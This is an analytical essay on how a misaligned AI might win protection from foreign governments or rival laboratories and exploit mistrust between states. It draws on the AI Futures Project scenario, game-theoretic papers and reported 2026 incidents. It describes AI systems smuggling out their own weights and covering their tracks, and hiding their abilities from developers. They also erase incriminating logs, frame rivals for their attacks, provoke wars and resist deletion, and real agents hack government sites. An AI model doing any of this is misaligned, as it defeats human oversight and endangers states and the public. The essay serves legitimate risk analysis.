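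Those allies accept quickly, and some other countries take the computing power. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They think the American offer would leave them dependent on the United States, whereas they would control their own copy of Agent-4. At first they give it only low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, and some governments then bring it into policing and cyberdefence, where it quickly reduces crime. As tension with the United States rises, many put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Even then, Agent-4 and a Chinese AI allied with it give themselves only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and they settle for a deal with Elara-3.

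The story's main author wrote that its events are what he considers most likely. Kokotajlo and another colleague agreed only that they are at least plausible. Kokotajlo found the sequence of a few months' upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's crisis exercises, but he thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

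The author isn't sure that inspectors could reliably recognise Agent-4. If they couldn't, they would need a more intrusive way to check what foreign data centres were running. He also says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which is part of the reason the Americans in his scenario have a trustworthy model to share. He chose an ending in which the treaty holds partly because it was easier to work out.

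A scenario like this can show that the steps of an argument fit together, but not how many governments would accept the AI's offer, because the author decides that.

### Getting a copy to a government that can run it

An AI could contact a foreign government without being able to work for it. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can cut off access. The government therefore needs its own copy of the weights, and the developer could prevent the arrangement by keeping them secure. One commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario thought it overemphasized the loss of the weights.

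The host also needs enough suitable chips, which are scarce. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training a new one, so scarcity keeps fewer countries from hosting a model than from training one. But it still limits how many copies a host can run at once, and therefore how much work it gets from them.

A stolen model also becomes outdated, because its developer goes on to build better ones while a host with few chips may be unable to train a successor. The hosts in the scenario and Agent-4 both know that the United States will eventually outstrip them even if they work together, which is one reason Agent-4 settles early. The same reader complained that the scenario neglected the fight over chips, since states might destroy chip factories to stop a rival from getting ahead. A weak state sheltering a hunted AI would be at a disadvantage in such a fight.

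### What a host could not get elsewhere

In June 2026 several governments wanted a model that only one country could supply. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at hacking, which also makes them useful for finding and fixing weaknesses in one's own systems. The company offered the European Union access early that month, after weeks of negotiation. On 12 June the US government barred everyone who was not a US national from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, and the EU lost its access within days of the offer. The US government lifted the ban on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026) but kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

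The EU reacted mildly. It sought further talks with Anthropic and noted that it could use an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. An executive at the AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with the Americans where they could, and added, "We'll build around what we can't." So governments want these models badly and dislike depending on a supplier that can cut them off. But the EU had a substitute and good reason to expect that the ban might not last, and nobody was offering it a model condemned by its own maker.

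The United States and China have leading models of their own and would lose the least by refusing a misaligned one, so in the scenario Agent-4 looks elsewhere. Its most likely hosts are countries that have large data centres but no comparable model, and whose poor relations with the United States make them dislike the American alternative. The AI gains less from these countries because they have fewer chips and weaker armed forces. Their motive also differs slightly from the rivalry between the two leading powers, since they fear being left behind by both.

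The American counter-offer is meant to make Agent-4 unnecessary, but the United States in the scenario does not promise access to its later, more capable models. A government that remembered June 2026 might also wonder how long its present access would last. It might have heard similar warnings about commercial offers. In *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, Chang (2026) reports that Stanford researchers concluded packages from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give a country more say over where its AI runs and under whose laws, but not over the technology itself.

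The United States could make its offer more convincing by handing over Elara-3's weights. But then it could no longer withdraw the model from a country that broke the rules, and it would have given its rivals a copy of its best system.

### Why a government might believe the offer

A government can check some of what an AI claims to offer. If the AI says it can find flaws in a ministry's network, officials can ask it for one and see whether the flaw is real. They can't use a trial to check whether the AI will still be serving them in two years, because an AI with hidden aims would behave well during the trial.

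An impressive demonstration also gives the host more reason to be afraid. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show when AIs would conceal their abilities. Suppose that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, that such AIs are not too common, and that hiding their abilities is easy enough. Then every highly capable AI hides its abilities, including the aligned ones. The model has a single human audience. If there were two, a developer and a buyer, the AI would do best to look weak to the developer and strong to the buyer. They could discover this by sharing what they had seen, but they probably won't if they are rivals.

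States also distrust technology that comes from a rival. When the Chinese company in the scenario acquires Agent-4, its staff tell their own AI to watch out for American trickery. A real government would certainly worry that the model was a trap, and this might be enough for it to refuse. But the United States, where Agent-4 was developed, has condemned the model and is imposing sanctions on countries that use it, which it would be unlikely to do if it had planted the model as a trap. The sanctions are expensive for the United States as well as for the host, so they are good evidence that it doesn't want anyone to run the model. However, the United States would oppose the model whether it was dangerous or merely useful, so the host can't tell from the sanctions which it is.

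Governments sometimes use products from suppliers they distrust. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House was discussing how to deploy an early version of Mythos in the federal government while the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was with the company, though, and nobody in government seems to have thought the model had aims of its own.

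### Fearing the rival more

A government might host an AI it considers dangerous if it thinks the alternative is more dangerous. In April 1917 Germany, which was at war with Russia, let Lenin cross its territory by train on his way home from exile. Germany's leaders disliked revolutionary socialism, but they hoped he would weaken the Russian war effort. The Bolsheviks took power that November and signed a separate peace in March 1918, which took Russia out of the war. Later that year, Soviet diplomats in Berlin were helping German revolutionaries.

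Suppose officials think a rival has a 30 per cent chance of taking control of their country if they turn the AI away. Hosting it would cut this to 10 per cent but add a 15 per cent chance that the AI takes control instead. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will accept, because the total risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent. They would refuse if they put the risk from the AI above 20 per cent. So the AI can win them over by seeming safer, as the off-switch helps it do, or by making the rival seem more threatening, as Agent-4's account of American ambitions does.

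The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else if the AI takes control. It also treats the government as a single person who wants what is best for the country. A leader who expects to be overthrown might want an AI that can watch the army, regardless of its effect on national security.

Germany in 1917 was already in a war it might lose. Governments at peace have less reason to gamble, which is probably the best reason to doubt that many would accept the offer in ordinary times. This is less reassuring in a crisis, since the hosts in the scenario give Agent-4 control over weapons only once they expect a war.

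### Defectors, mercenaries and proxies

Governments have long employed people whose loyalty they doubt. Economists use principal-agent theory to study the general problem of how an employer (the principal) can get good work from someone (the agent) who has different aims and whom the employer cannot fully observe. Before it is hired, the agent knows more about its own abilities and intentions than the employer does. Afterwards, it can do things the employer doesn't see. Employers respond by checking references, supervising the work, paying by results and threatening dismissal.

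A defector brings knowledge of the side he has left, but he may be a plant. When Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964, some CIA officers suspected that Moscow had sent him. The agency confined him for more than three years before deciding that he was genuine. A state that received an AI defector could question it more thoroughly than the CIA could question Nosenko, by running several copies separately, asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. But a human defector usually gives up his career and home, and often his family, which is some evidence that he is sincere, while an AI gives up nothing by changing sides if other copies of it keep working for the original side.

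A mercenary works for pay and may leave for a better offer. In 1447 the new republic of Milan hired the commander Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He defeated the Venetians in 1448, then allied with them against Milan and became its duke in 1450. Unlike Sforza, copies of an AI can work for both sides at once, and when the weights are public, as Agent-4's are, a host cannot buy exclusive service. The copies serving two enemies might even help each other.

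A proxy force fights for its own cause with a foreign sponsor's money and weapons. During the 1980s the United States armed Afghan groups against the Soviet Union, mostly through Pakistan's intelligence service, which gave the largest share to Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an Islamist leader hostile to the United States. This may be the closest of the three comparisons, because an AI and its host would share an opponent but not a goal. A host can cut an AI's power, just as a sponsor can stop supplying a proxy. But proxies usually operate outside the sponsor's country, while an AI that defended a government's networks and planned its operations would work inside that government.

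The threat of dismissal is also less effective against an AI if other copies of it can keep pursuing its goal. If dismissed, the AI would lose the host's computers and whatever influence it had there. That loss might matter to it a great deal, but it would not be risking everything, as a human agent might.

### Whether the bargain can hold

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), asks when humans and AIs with conflicting goals could reach a settlement. He starts from a standard model in which two sides are dividing resources and war would destroy some of them. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war, and such divisions exist because the two expected shares add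 up to only 0.8.

This suggests that a host and its AI should be able to reach a deal. Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AIs might fail to. One is that they may disagree about who would win a war. If each side in the example thought its chance was 70 per cent, each would expect 0.56 from war, and no division could satisfy both. He thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and many people won't believe that an AI could ever be a serious opponent.

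Goldstein's second reason is that AIs are likely to become more powerful. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. The third reason is a lack of focal points. These are obvious stopping places, such as a river or a ban on nuclear weapons, that let enemies limit a war without a formal agreement. An AI has no cities or civilians of its own that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. The lack of focal points matters less to the original bargain than to any later fight between the host and the AI, since the AI's data centres may stand in the host's own cities.

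The growth of AI power is a particular problem for the promise of an off-switch. Goldstein points out that some bargains are unstable because the thing being divided is itself a source of power. When two countries dispute a piece of high ground, for example, whoever gets it can then demand more. An AI that accepts a working off-switch gives its host the means to go back on the rest of the bargain, but if the AI is free to improve itself, it may eventually be able to disable the switch. The host wants the switch to work, but it also wants the AI to improve, because it took in the AI to keep up with a rival and a model that never improves will soon be no help.

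Goldstein treats humanity as one side. Mohseni does much the same in a two-period model, in which humans stop developing more capable AI when they foresee that continuing would leave them with worse terms later. A host with a rival has more to lose by stopping, since the rival may not stop. It might therefore continue development past the point where a united humanity would have stopped.

An AI might find a way to bind itself. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. But he is discussing AIs that bargain with each other, and human officials might not be able to tell a real commitment from a fake one. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, which they argue would reduce the risk of catastrophe. These rights would be of little use to a fugitive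 AI if its only contract were with the government that controlled the courts. Mohseni adds that such rights can support trade only while the AI gains more from continuing to trade than from cheating. He thinks ways of binding an AI are most likely to work if humans set them up while they still have leverage, before the AI can outthink whoever enforces them.

However, a bargain can begin without binding promises if each step is worth taking by itself. The scenario's hosts start with minor tasks and can stop after any of them. They decide only which useful thing to let Agent-4 do next, so they never face a single decision about whether to give it control of their armed forces.

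### Using the AI and then deleting it

A serious objection to the idea that hosting gives an AI lasting power is that a prudent host might run the AI for six months, keep the missile designs and the repaired software, and delete the model. A country with good engineers and a strictly confined copy might well succeed at this. In the scenario, China's leading company does something similar when it uses Agent-4 to improve its own AI, then freezes Agent-4 once the two are about equally capable.

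Using the AI and then deleting it would work best for results that remain useful without it, such as a missile design. But a network has to be defended against new attacks every day, and the rival's progress also creates new work. An AI that expected deletion could hold back its best ideas, or build systems that only it could maintain. Deletion removes only the copies that the host can find. In the scenario, China's freeze comes too late because other copies are already running elsewhere.

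In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. If human workers and the infrastructure they maintain account for 70 per cent of that output, it will concede up to 70 per cent of the available resources to keep them. If it can do nearly everything alone, it will concede almost nothing, and humans will do well only if they can inflict losses that are large compared with what the AI can produce. The model covers humanity as a whole, but a host would be in a similar position. Its control over the AI depends on how much the AI still needs its chips, electricity and staff.

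Competition between hosts would weaken this control. In the model, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets no more than it would have had with no agreement. A dozen governments with similar data centres could end up competing for the AI's favour by relaxing their restrictions on it. They would do better to form a coalition that controlled the supply of computing power, but governments that took in the AI because they distrusted others may find that hard.

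Goldstein also worries about states with weak political institutions, where an AI might win a civil war and form its own state. He suggests that other countries commit in advance to intervening. He also proposes slower growth in AI capabilities and more trade between humans and AIs, so that both have more to lose from war. Slower growth would make it easier for a host to keep control, but a host trying to catch up with the United States would be among the last to agree to it. Trade is even more problematic, because an AI and its host may keep the peace by trading in weapons for use against someone else.

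Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. One reader objected that negotiating with an AI would be as impossible as negotiating with a hurricane, and Goldstein accepts this for AIs far stronger than humans.

### When the buyer is a rival laboratory

An AI could make a similar offer to a laboratory that competes with its developer. The laboratory would mainly want help building better models. It could use new training methods at once, whereas a state may wait years for a new weapon to enter service. It might also lose customers and investors if it fell a few months behind.

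A laboratory can also do without the AI more easily than most governments can. It probably has a model nearly as good, and it employs people who know how to test and confine one. Once it has learned the AI's methods, it can build them into its own system and delete the AI. It may not even need the AI's weights, because it could use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the White House has accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". A misaligned AI would gain little from distillation unless the new model picked up its goals as well as its skills.

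The AI might therefore prefer influencing the laboratory's next model to being hosted there indefinitely. If researchers let it write training code or choose training data, it could try to give the successor goals like its own. If it succeeded, the laboratory would be spending its money and chips on a system that served the AI's purposes, and might delete the original without realizing that its goals had survived.

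A competitor in the same country cannot offer a misaligned AI much protection, because one government could order both companies to stop. A foreign competitor can protect it, but only with its own government's consent. In the scenario, state hackers bring Agent-4 to the Chinese laboratory. A laboratory hiding such a model from its government would have to explain what its chips were doing.

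## Hiding behind mutual distrust

Distrust between governments can also help a misaligned AI that none of them has agreed to shelter, by leading them into two kinds of mistake. First, a government may blame its rival for damage the AI caused. Second, a government running the AI may dismiss a warning from a rival country that it is dangerous, believing the warning is a manoeuvre.

Misattribution protects an AI that has already acted, because investigators are looking for someone else. Distrust can also protect an AI before it has done anything, because officials who don't believe a warning about it see no reason to switch it off.

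Either mistake can happen without the AI intending it. An AI agent might break into a foreign ministry's network just to get a file, and then benefit when the ministry blames foreign spies. Or it might choose the target and leave misleading clues so that the ministry will blame foreign spies. The risk of wrongful retaliation is similar in both cases, but an AI that wants the confusion will keep adding to it during the investigation. No AI is known to have framed a state on purpose.

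In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, Agent-4 could smuggle its own weights out of its developer's data centre, but it would have no alibi if anyone caught it. Since it helps run the developer's security, it instead lets the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and covers the tracks. If the Americans had discovered the loss, they would have blamed Chinese hackers, which would have been true but incomplete. Later, whenever word gets out that Agent-4 has helped criminals, it claims that they tricked it into ignoring its restrictions. Both stories are easy to believe because real hackers and criminals do such things.

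### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND researchers used to study the problem of misattribution. Fifty people took part, 11 to 14 at a time, including current and former officials as well as analysts. They played the members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis.

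At the start, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and the American government can't work out who is responsible.

The players in all four runs discussed who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

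The players also worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. This would help an AI that struck repeatedly, because each new attack would make the victim less willing to wait for evidence.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The players listed strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would reduce the damage at home but do little about an AI running in other countries.

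A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. The players in every run now said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and that a private channel to Beijing would help if it had been set up beforehand. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. If Chinese officials had seen American forces preparing to deter them, they might well have thought that the Americans still blamed China for the attack.

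The exercise is good evidence that experienced people would respond very differently depending on the culprit, but weaker evidence of what a government would do. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players had come to an exercise about advanced AI, so they probably thought of a rogue AI sooner than officials would during a real attack on Los Angeles. All of them played Americans, which leaves out how China would have interpreted their moves. The organisers also told them who the culprit was after a week, so the exercise can't show how long a government would keep blaming the wrong one.

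The AI in the story also made no attempt to incriminate China. American suspicion of China was enough to make it a suspect.

### Starting a war between two others

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two powers. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) as one of several ways in which a nuclear war might begin. A smaller nuclear power might, for example, attack one superpower in the hope that it would blame the other. In a 2021 article on AI and nuclear risk, the political scientist James Johnson argued that AI and related technologies could give more third parties the means to provoke such a war, including groups without nuclear weapons, since forged information might be enough where a missile was once needed. Johnson was mainly concerned with people who use AI as a tool, but a misaligned AI could itself be the third party.

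For a catalytic war to happen, the two powers must already think each other capable of the attack. The victim must also be unable to identify the real attacker before it retaliates, or unwilling to wait. And the third party must expect to be better off afterwards.

The last condition is the hardest for an AI to meet. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy many of the data centres and power stations it runs on. Unless the AI could operate without them, or gave the risk very little weight, it would gain more from a long crisis in which the two governments refused to talk to each other and kept buying weapons.

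Clear historical attempts are hard to find, and one of the better known failed. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had a group of agents plant firebombs at American and British sites in Egypt. It hoped that Egyptian extremists would be blamed and that Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. One bomb caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema. The Egyptians arrested the group, and the scandal troubled Israeli politics for years.

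Accidental provocation may be more common. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the Gulf, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them. The teenagers had no interest in Iraq, but the timing made their break-ins look like an Iraqi attack.

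An AI can also create a false impression of a rival without attacking anyone. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a former White House official, recounts a September 2026 report that American forces had been preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East because they believed China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials then checked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had made it up. Alpert writes that this almost led to a conflict. That may be too strong, since an interception falls short of war and the officials caught the mistake. But a chatbot inside a government's own intelligence service had created the kind of false impression that a catalytic attacker would have to create from outside, and nothing suggests that it was trying to.

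In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally try to escalate a conflict into a war that they hope will cripple humanity's defences. When an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The AIs conclude from this restraint that they probably can't push the escalation far enough, and they begin to negotiate. Even with very capable AIs, the plan depends on how the attacked country responds.

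### Twelve weeks to find out

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on health. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

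Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file. The site held only aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

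Nobody in the Australian government noticed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to its medical statistics portal. OpenAI found out on 11 August, while reviewing a huge number of earlier training and test runs. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and didn't mention it. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, during a routine check. After the weekend they began to test whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

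The victim learned of the break-in 84 days after it happened and 30 days after the developer found out. This was an easy case, in which a company admitted to a friendly government an intrusion that did little harm. The Australians did not have to work out who was responsible, because OpenAI told them. If it had kept quiet, they might never have known about the intrusion. Whether to tell them was up to the company, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament. In November the government said that it would make such reports compulsory (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

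The risk of a wrongful accusation begins when the victim notices an attack and ends when the developer discovers that its own system was responsible and says so. In Australia there was no such period, because OpenAI noticed the intrusion first. In July, the AI company Hugging Face noticed first. It could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but did not identify the source until OpenAI came forward, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). As a company, Hugging Face could not retaliate with military force, and it had no particular reason to suspect a foreign government.

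### If the website had been Chinese

Alpert thinks that if the agent had been Russian or Chinese, Australia would have assumed a hostile government had sent it for a reason. The news from Australia broke during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and in *US v China* Alpert takes this as a reminder that the two powers need safeguards of their own.

Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank, raised with Channel 4 News the possibility that an American AI agent could hack a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent an American one. Each government would then need some way to convince the other that the AI had acted by itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the same programme that this becomes more dangerous the less the two countries trust each other, because people cannot tell whether a model has gone wrong or somebody meant it to act that way.

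Suppose the Medicare break-in happens again with the same delays, but the server belongs to a Chinese ministry whose staff notice at once. They see that someone using American computers has read internal files and tested whether the server will accept new ones, as a spy might before a larger operation. Beijing complains to Washington. OpenAI will not find out for nearly eight weeks, so the American government knows nothing about the break-in and sincerely denies any involvement.

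In September OpenAI announces that one of its agents was responsible. To Beijing, the Americans appear to have changed their story. They first said they had nothing to do with it, and now they say an American system did it but nobody told it to. Both statements are true, but each would have been more convincing alone. A Chinese analyst could reasonably point out that an intelligence agency caught in the act would say the same thing.

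Qian thinks a warning system is needed to keep small incidents from growing into a crisis. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In June, the American government would have sent an honest but mistaken message through this channel, because it did not yet know what had happened.

### How much a denial is worth

A rival's denial is only weak evidence that it is innocent. Suppose that a victim thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rogue AI attacked it and a 90 per cent chance that its rival did. Suppose also that an innocent rival would always deny the attack, while a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time and otherwise admit it, perhaps to make a threat clear.

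Suppose a rogue AI is responsible for 100 of 1,000 such cases and the victim's rival is responsible for the other 900. All 100 innocent rivals deny responsibility, and so do 855 of the 900 guilty ones. Only 100 of the 955 denials are true, so a denial should raise the victim's estimate that an AI was responsible from 10 per cent to 100/955, or about 10.5 per cent.

The victim then asks to send inspectors to the rival's data centres. Suppose an innocent rival would let them in 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent. The table shows the number of cases with each response.

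| What the rival does | A rogue AI did it | The rival did it | Chance that it was a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies responsibility | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |
| Admits inspectors | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Refuses inspectors | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

The chance that the rival is innocent rises to about 47 per cent if it lets the inspectors in, before they have found anything, and falls to 2.4 per cent if it refuses. Yet one innocent rival in five refuses, because governments also have reasons unrelated to the attack for keeping foreigners out of their data centres.

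Whether 47 per cent is enough to prevent a war depends on which mistake the victim fears more. Say that retaliating against an innocent rival would do the victim 20 units of harm, and failing to retaliate against a guilty one would do it 10. It should then retaliate only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be guilty. After the denial, it still thinks guilt is 89.5 per cent likely and retaliates, but once the rival lets inspectors in, the likelihood falls to 53 per cent and it waits.

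These figures are invented, but the result for denials doesn't depend much on them, because nearly everyone accused of a serious attack will deny it. The result for inspections depends heavily on the victim's first estimate. A victim that first thought the two explanations equally likely would put the chance of a rogue AI at 89 per cent once the rival let inspectors in.

The example also assumes that an innocent rival has little to hide. Suppose instead that the rival is secretly hosting the AI, and that the AI attacked from the rival's data centres without being ordered to. Inspectors would find the AI there, along with evidence that the attack came from the rival's machines. The rival might be as reluctant to admit inspectors as a guilty one would be, and if it admitted them just as rarely, the 47 per cent would fall back to 10. An AI that wanted its host to take the blame could therefore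 attack from the host's computers. This would be risky, because the host also has access to those computers and might work out what the AI had done.

### Warnings and what they cost

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. A hiker who tells her companion that a bridge is loose has no reason to lie, since they both want to get home. But listeners learn little from someone who would say the same thing whether or not it was true. A government that wants its rival to give up a powerful AI would like the rival to believe that the AI is dangerous, even if it isn't, so the rival has good reason to ignore the government's warnings.

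When a warning alone wouldn't be believed, a state can make it credible by doing something that would hurt a liar more than the lie would help. In the earlier auction example, an AI was worth 10 to each of two states, and each lost 6 when it served the other. Suppose that both are running copies of the same model and State A warns State B that it is misaligned. If A is lying and the model is safe, A gains 6 by getting B to stop using it. A would lose 10 by shutting down its own copies, so it wouldn't do that just to support the lie. If A is telling the truth, it wants to shut down its own copies anyway. The warning alone is therefore very weak evidence, but B can learn a good deal if A also shuts down its copies.

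This stops working if A has another model that is nearly as good. A might then lose only 2 by giving up the first one, and a liar would gladly accept that loss to gain 6. B also has to be able to check that A has switched the first model off. The richest and most advanced state is the most likely to discover a dangerous model, but it is also the most likely to have a spare one, which makes its warnings harder to believe.

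A government could also publish its tests, but if it holds back the most revealing parts, its rival may suspect that those parts contradict the rest.

### Two readings of one set of tests

In the AI Futures Project scenario, a government publishes its evidence. When a memo about Agent-4's behaviour leaks to the press, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the competing company's model, to test each other.

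The US Department of Energy supervises the tests and gives isolated copies of each model the complete records of the other's memory and output. Over a week, the copies run hundreds of tests, setting each other tasks to check for sabotage and examining each other's internal activity for signs of deliberate deception. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against the people who made it. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, and each model belongs to a company that would gain if the other model were discredited.

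The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, has it shut down, and releases a redacted version of the report. Chinese experts study this version with the help of Deep-1, their leading company's model. Deep-1 is also misaligned and has allied with Agent-4, and it gently steers the experts towards doubt. Most remain uncertain, but they lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3, and that the Americans got rid of it because it would not help them dominate the world. This explanation appeals to Chinese leaders, who already thought the Americans wanted to dominate the world.

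By the standard of the previous example, the Americans have sent a costly signal by switching off their most capable AI in the middle of a race, which China soon leads. The signal fails because the Chinese have a different explanation for the same act. A government might switch off an AI because it is dangerous or because it is disobedient, and the government gives up the same advantage in either case. The signal rules out that the Americans secretly wanted to keep using Agent-4, but that was not the main Chinese suspicion.

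In the scenario, the Chinese experts can easily disbelieve the evidence because their adviser, Deep-1, is dishonest. Without Deep-1, they might have read the tests correctly, or at least agreed that they did not know. The difficulty is still plausible, because without AI help people would struggle to judge a report that took two advanced AIs a week to produce. Each government would probably use its own AI, which the rival's experts would also have little reason to trust.

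The Chinese company still freezes its copies of Agent-4, because it worries about sabotage and no longer needs them. So a warning that most experts doubt can have an effect if the people who receive it can take precautions without giving up much.

### American warnings in Chinese ears

Real warnings reached China from across the Pacific in 2026, though they were about AI in general rather than one particular model. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke, says that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Channel 4 News found the same attitude, and noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had combined his latest warning with a plea to President Trump to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

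Amodei also asked his own industry to slow down, which would hurt his company somewhat. But the chip restrictions would hurt China more, and a Chinese official who reads both requests in the same warning can't easily tell whether fear of AI or fear of China prompted it. Suspicion of such warnings isn't limited to China. Alpert grants that they may have been partly a way to promote Anthropic before it sold shares to the public.

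Beijing also sees some cause for concern about AI. In September 2026 China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Thorbecke, it warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Xi Jinping told Trump that AI must stay under human control. A paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

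American officials might ask whether the framework is also just talk. China also published it in English, and Thorbecke thinks it was clearly meant for Western readers. Naming loss of control as a danger does not oblige Beijing to give anything up, but it makes it harder for Beijing to claim later that the danger is an American invention.

A warning that a rival's AI is dangerously powerful can also draw more attention to the power than to the danger. Eric Xu, one of the chairmen of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

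Chinese state media were much more willing to believe that American agents had misbehaved. Yang (2026), in *Who's watching the machines?*, an article from the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, accepts that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without human direction and calls for better control of such agents. China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's foreign intelligence, drew a similar lesson after OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages to one another, including tips on cheating at their tasks and hiding what they were doing. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* reports that the ministry treated this as a real danger and complained that the companies involved had been slow to disclose it.

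An important Chinese security agency has publicly accepted that American AI agents can do harm that nobody ordered, which is encouraging for anyone worried about misattribution. But the victims were in America and Germany, and the story embarrassed an American company, so China lost nothing by believing it. OpenAI's statement was a confession because it increased the blame on OpenAI. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and the other suspect an American spy agency, the same statement would have been an excuse, because it would have reduced the blame on the spy agency.

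### When the evidence gets through

Even when states distrust each other, investigators often find the real culprit despite false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Within weeks, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged one of the main clues. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The forged clue could mislead a hasty reader, but a false story has to agree with everything investigators find later. The AI Futures Project scenario says this gives honest AIs an advantage over dishonest ones.

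Using that advantage takes time. The Kaspersky researchers had weeks, and no military strike on North Korea was imminent over the disrupted ceremony. Alpert points out that the Australian government also had weeks, while leaders in an acute crisis may have only minutes. He expects military decisions to get faster. An AI that wanted to exploit suspicion would therefore choose a moment when the two sides were already close to fighting.

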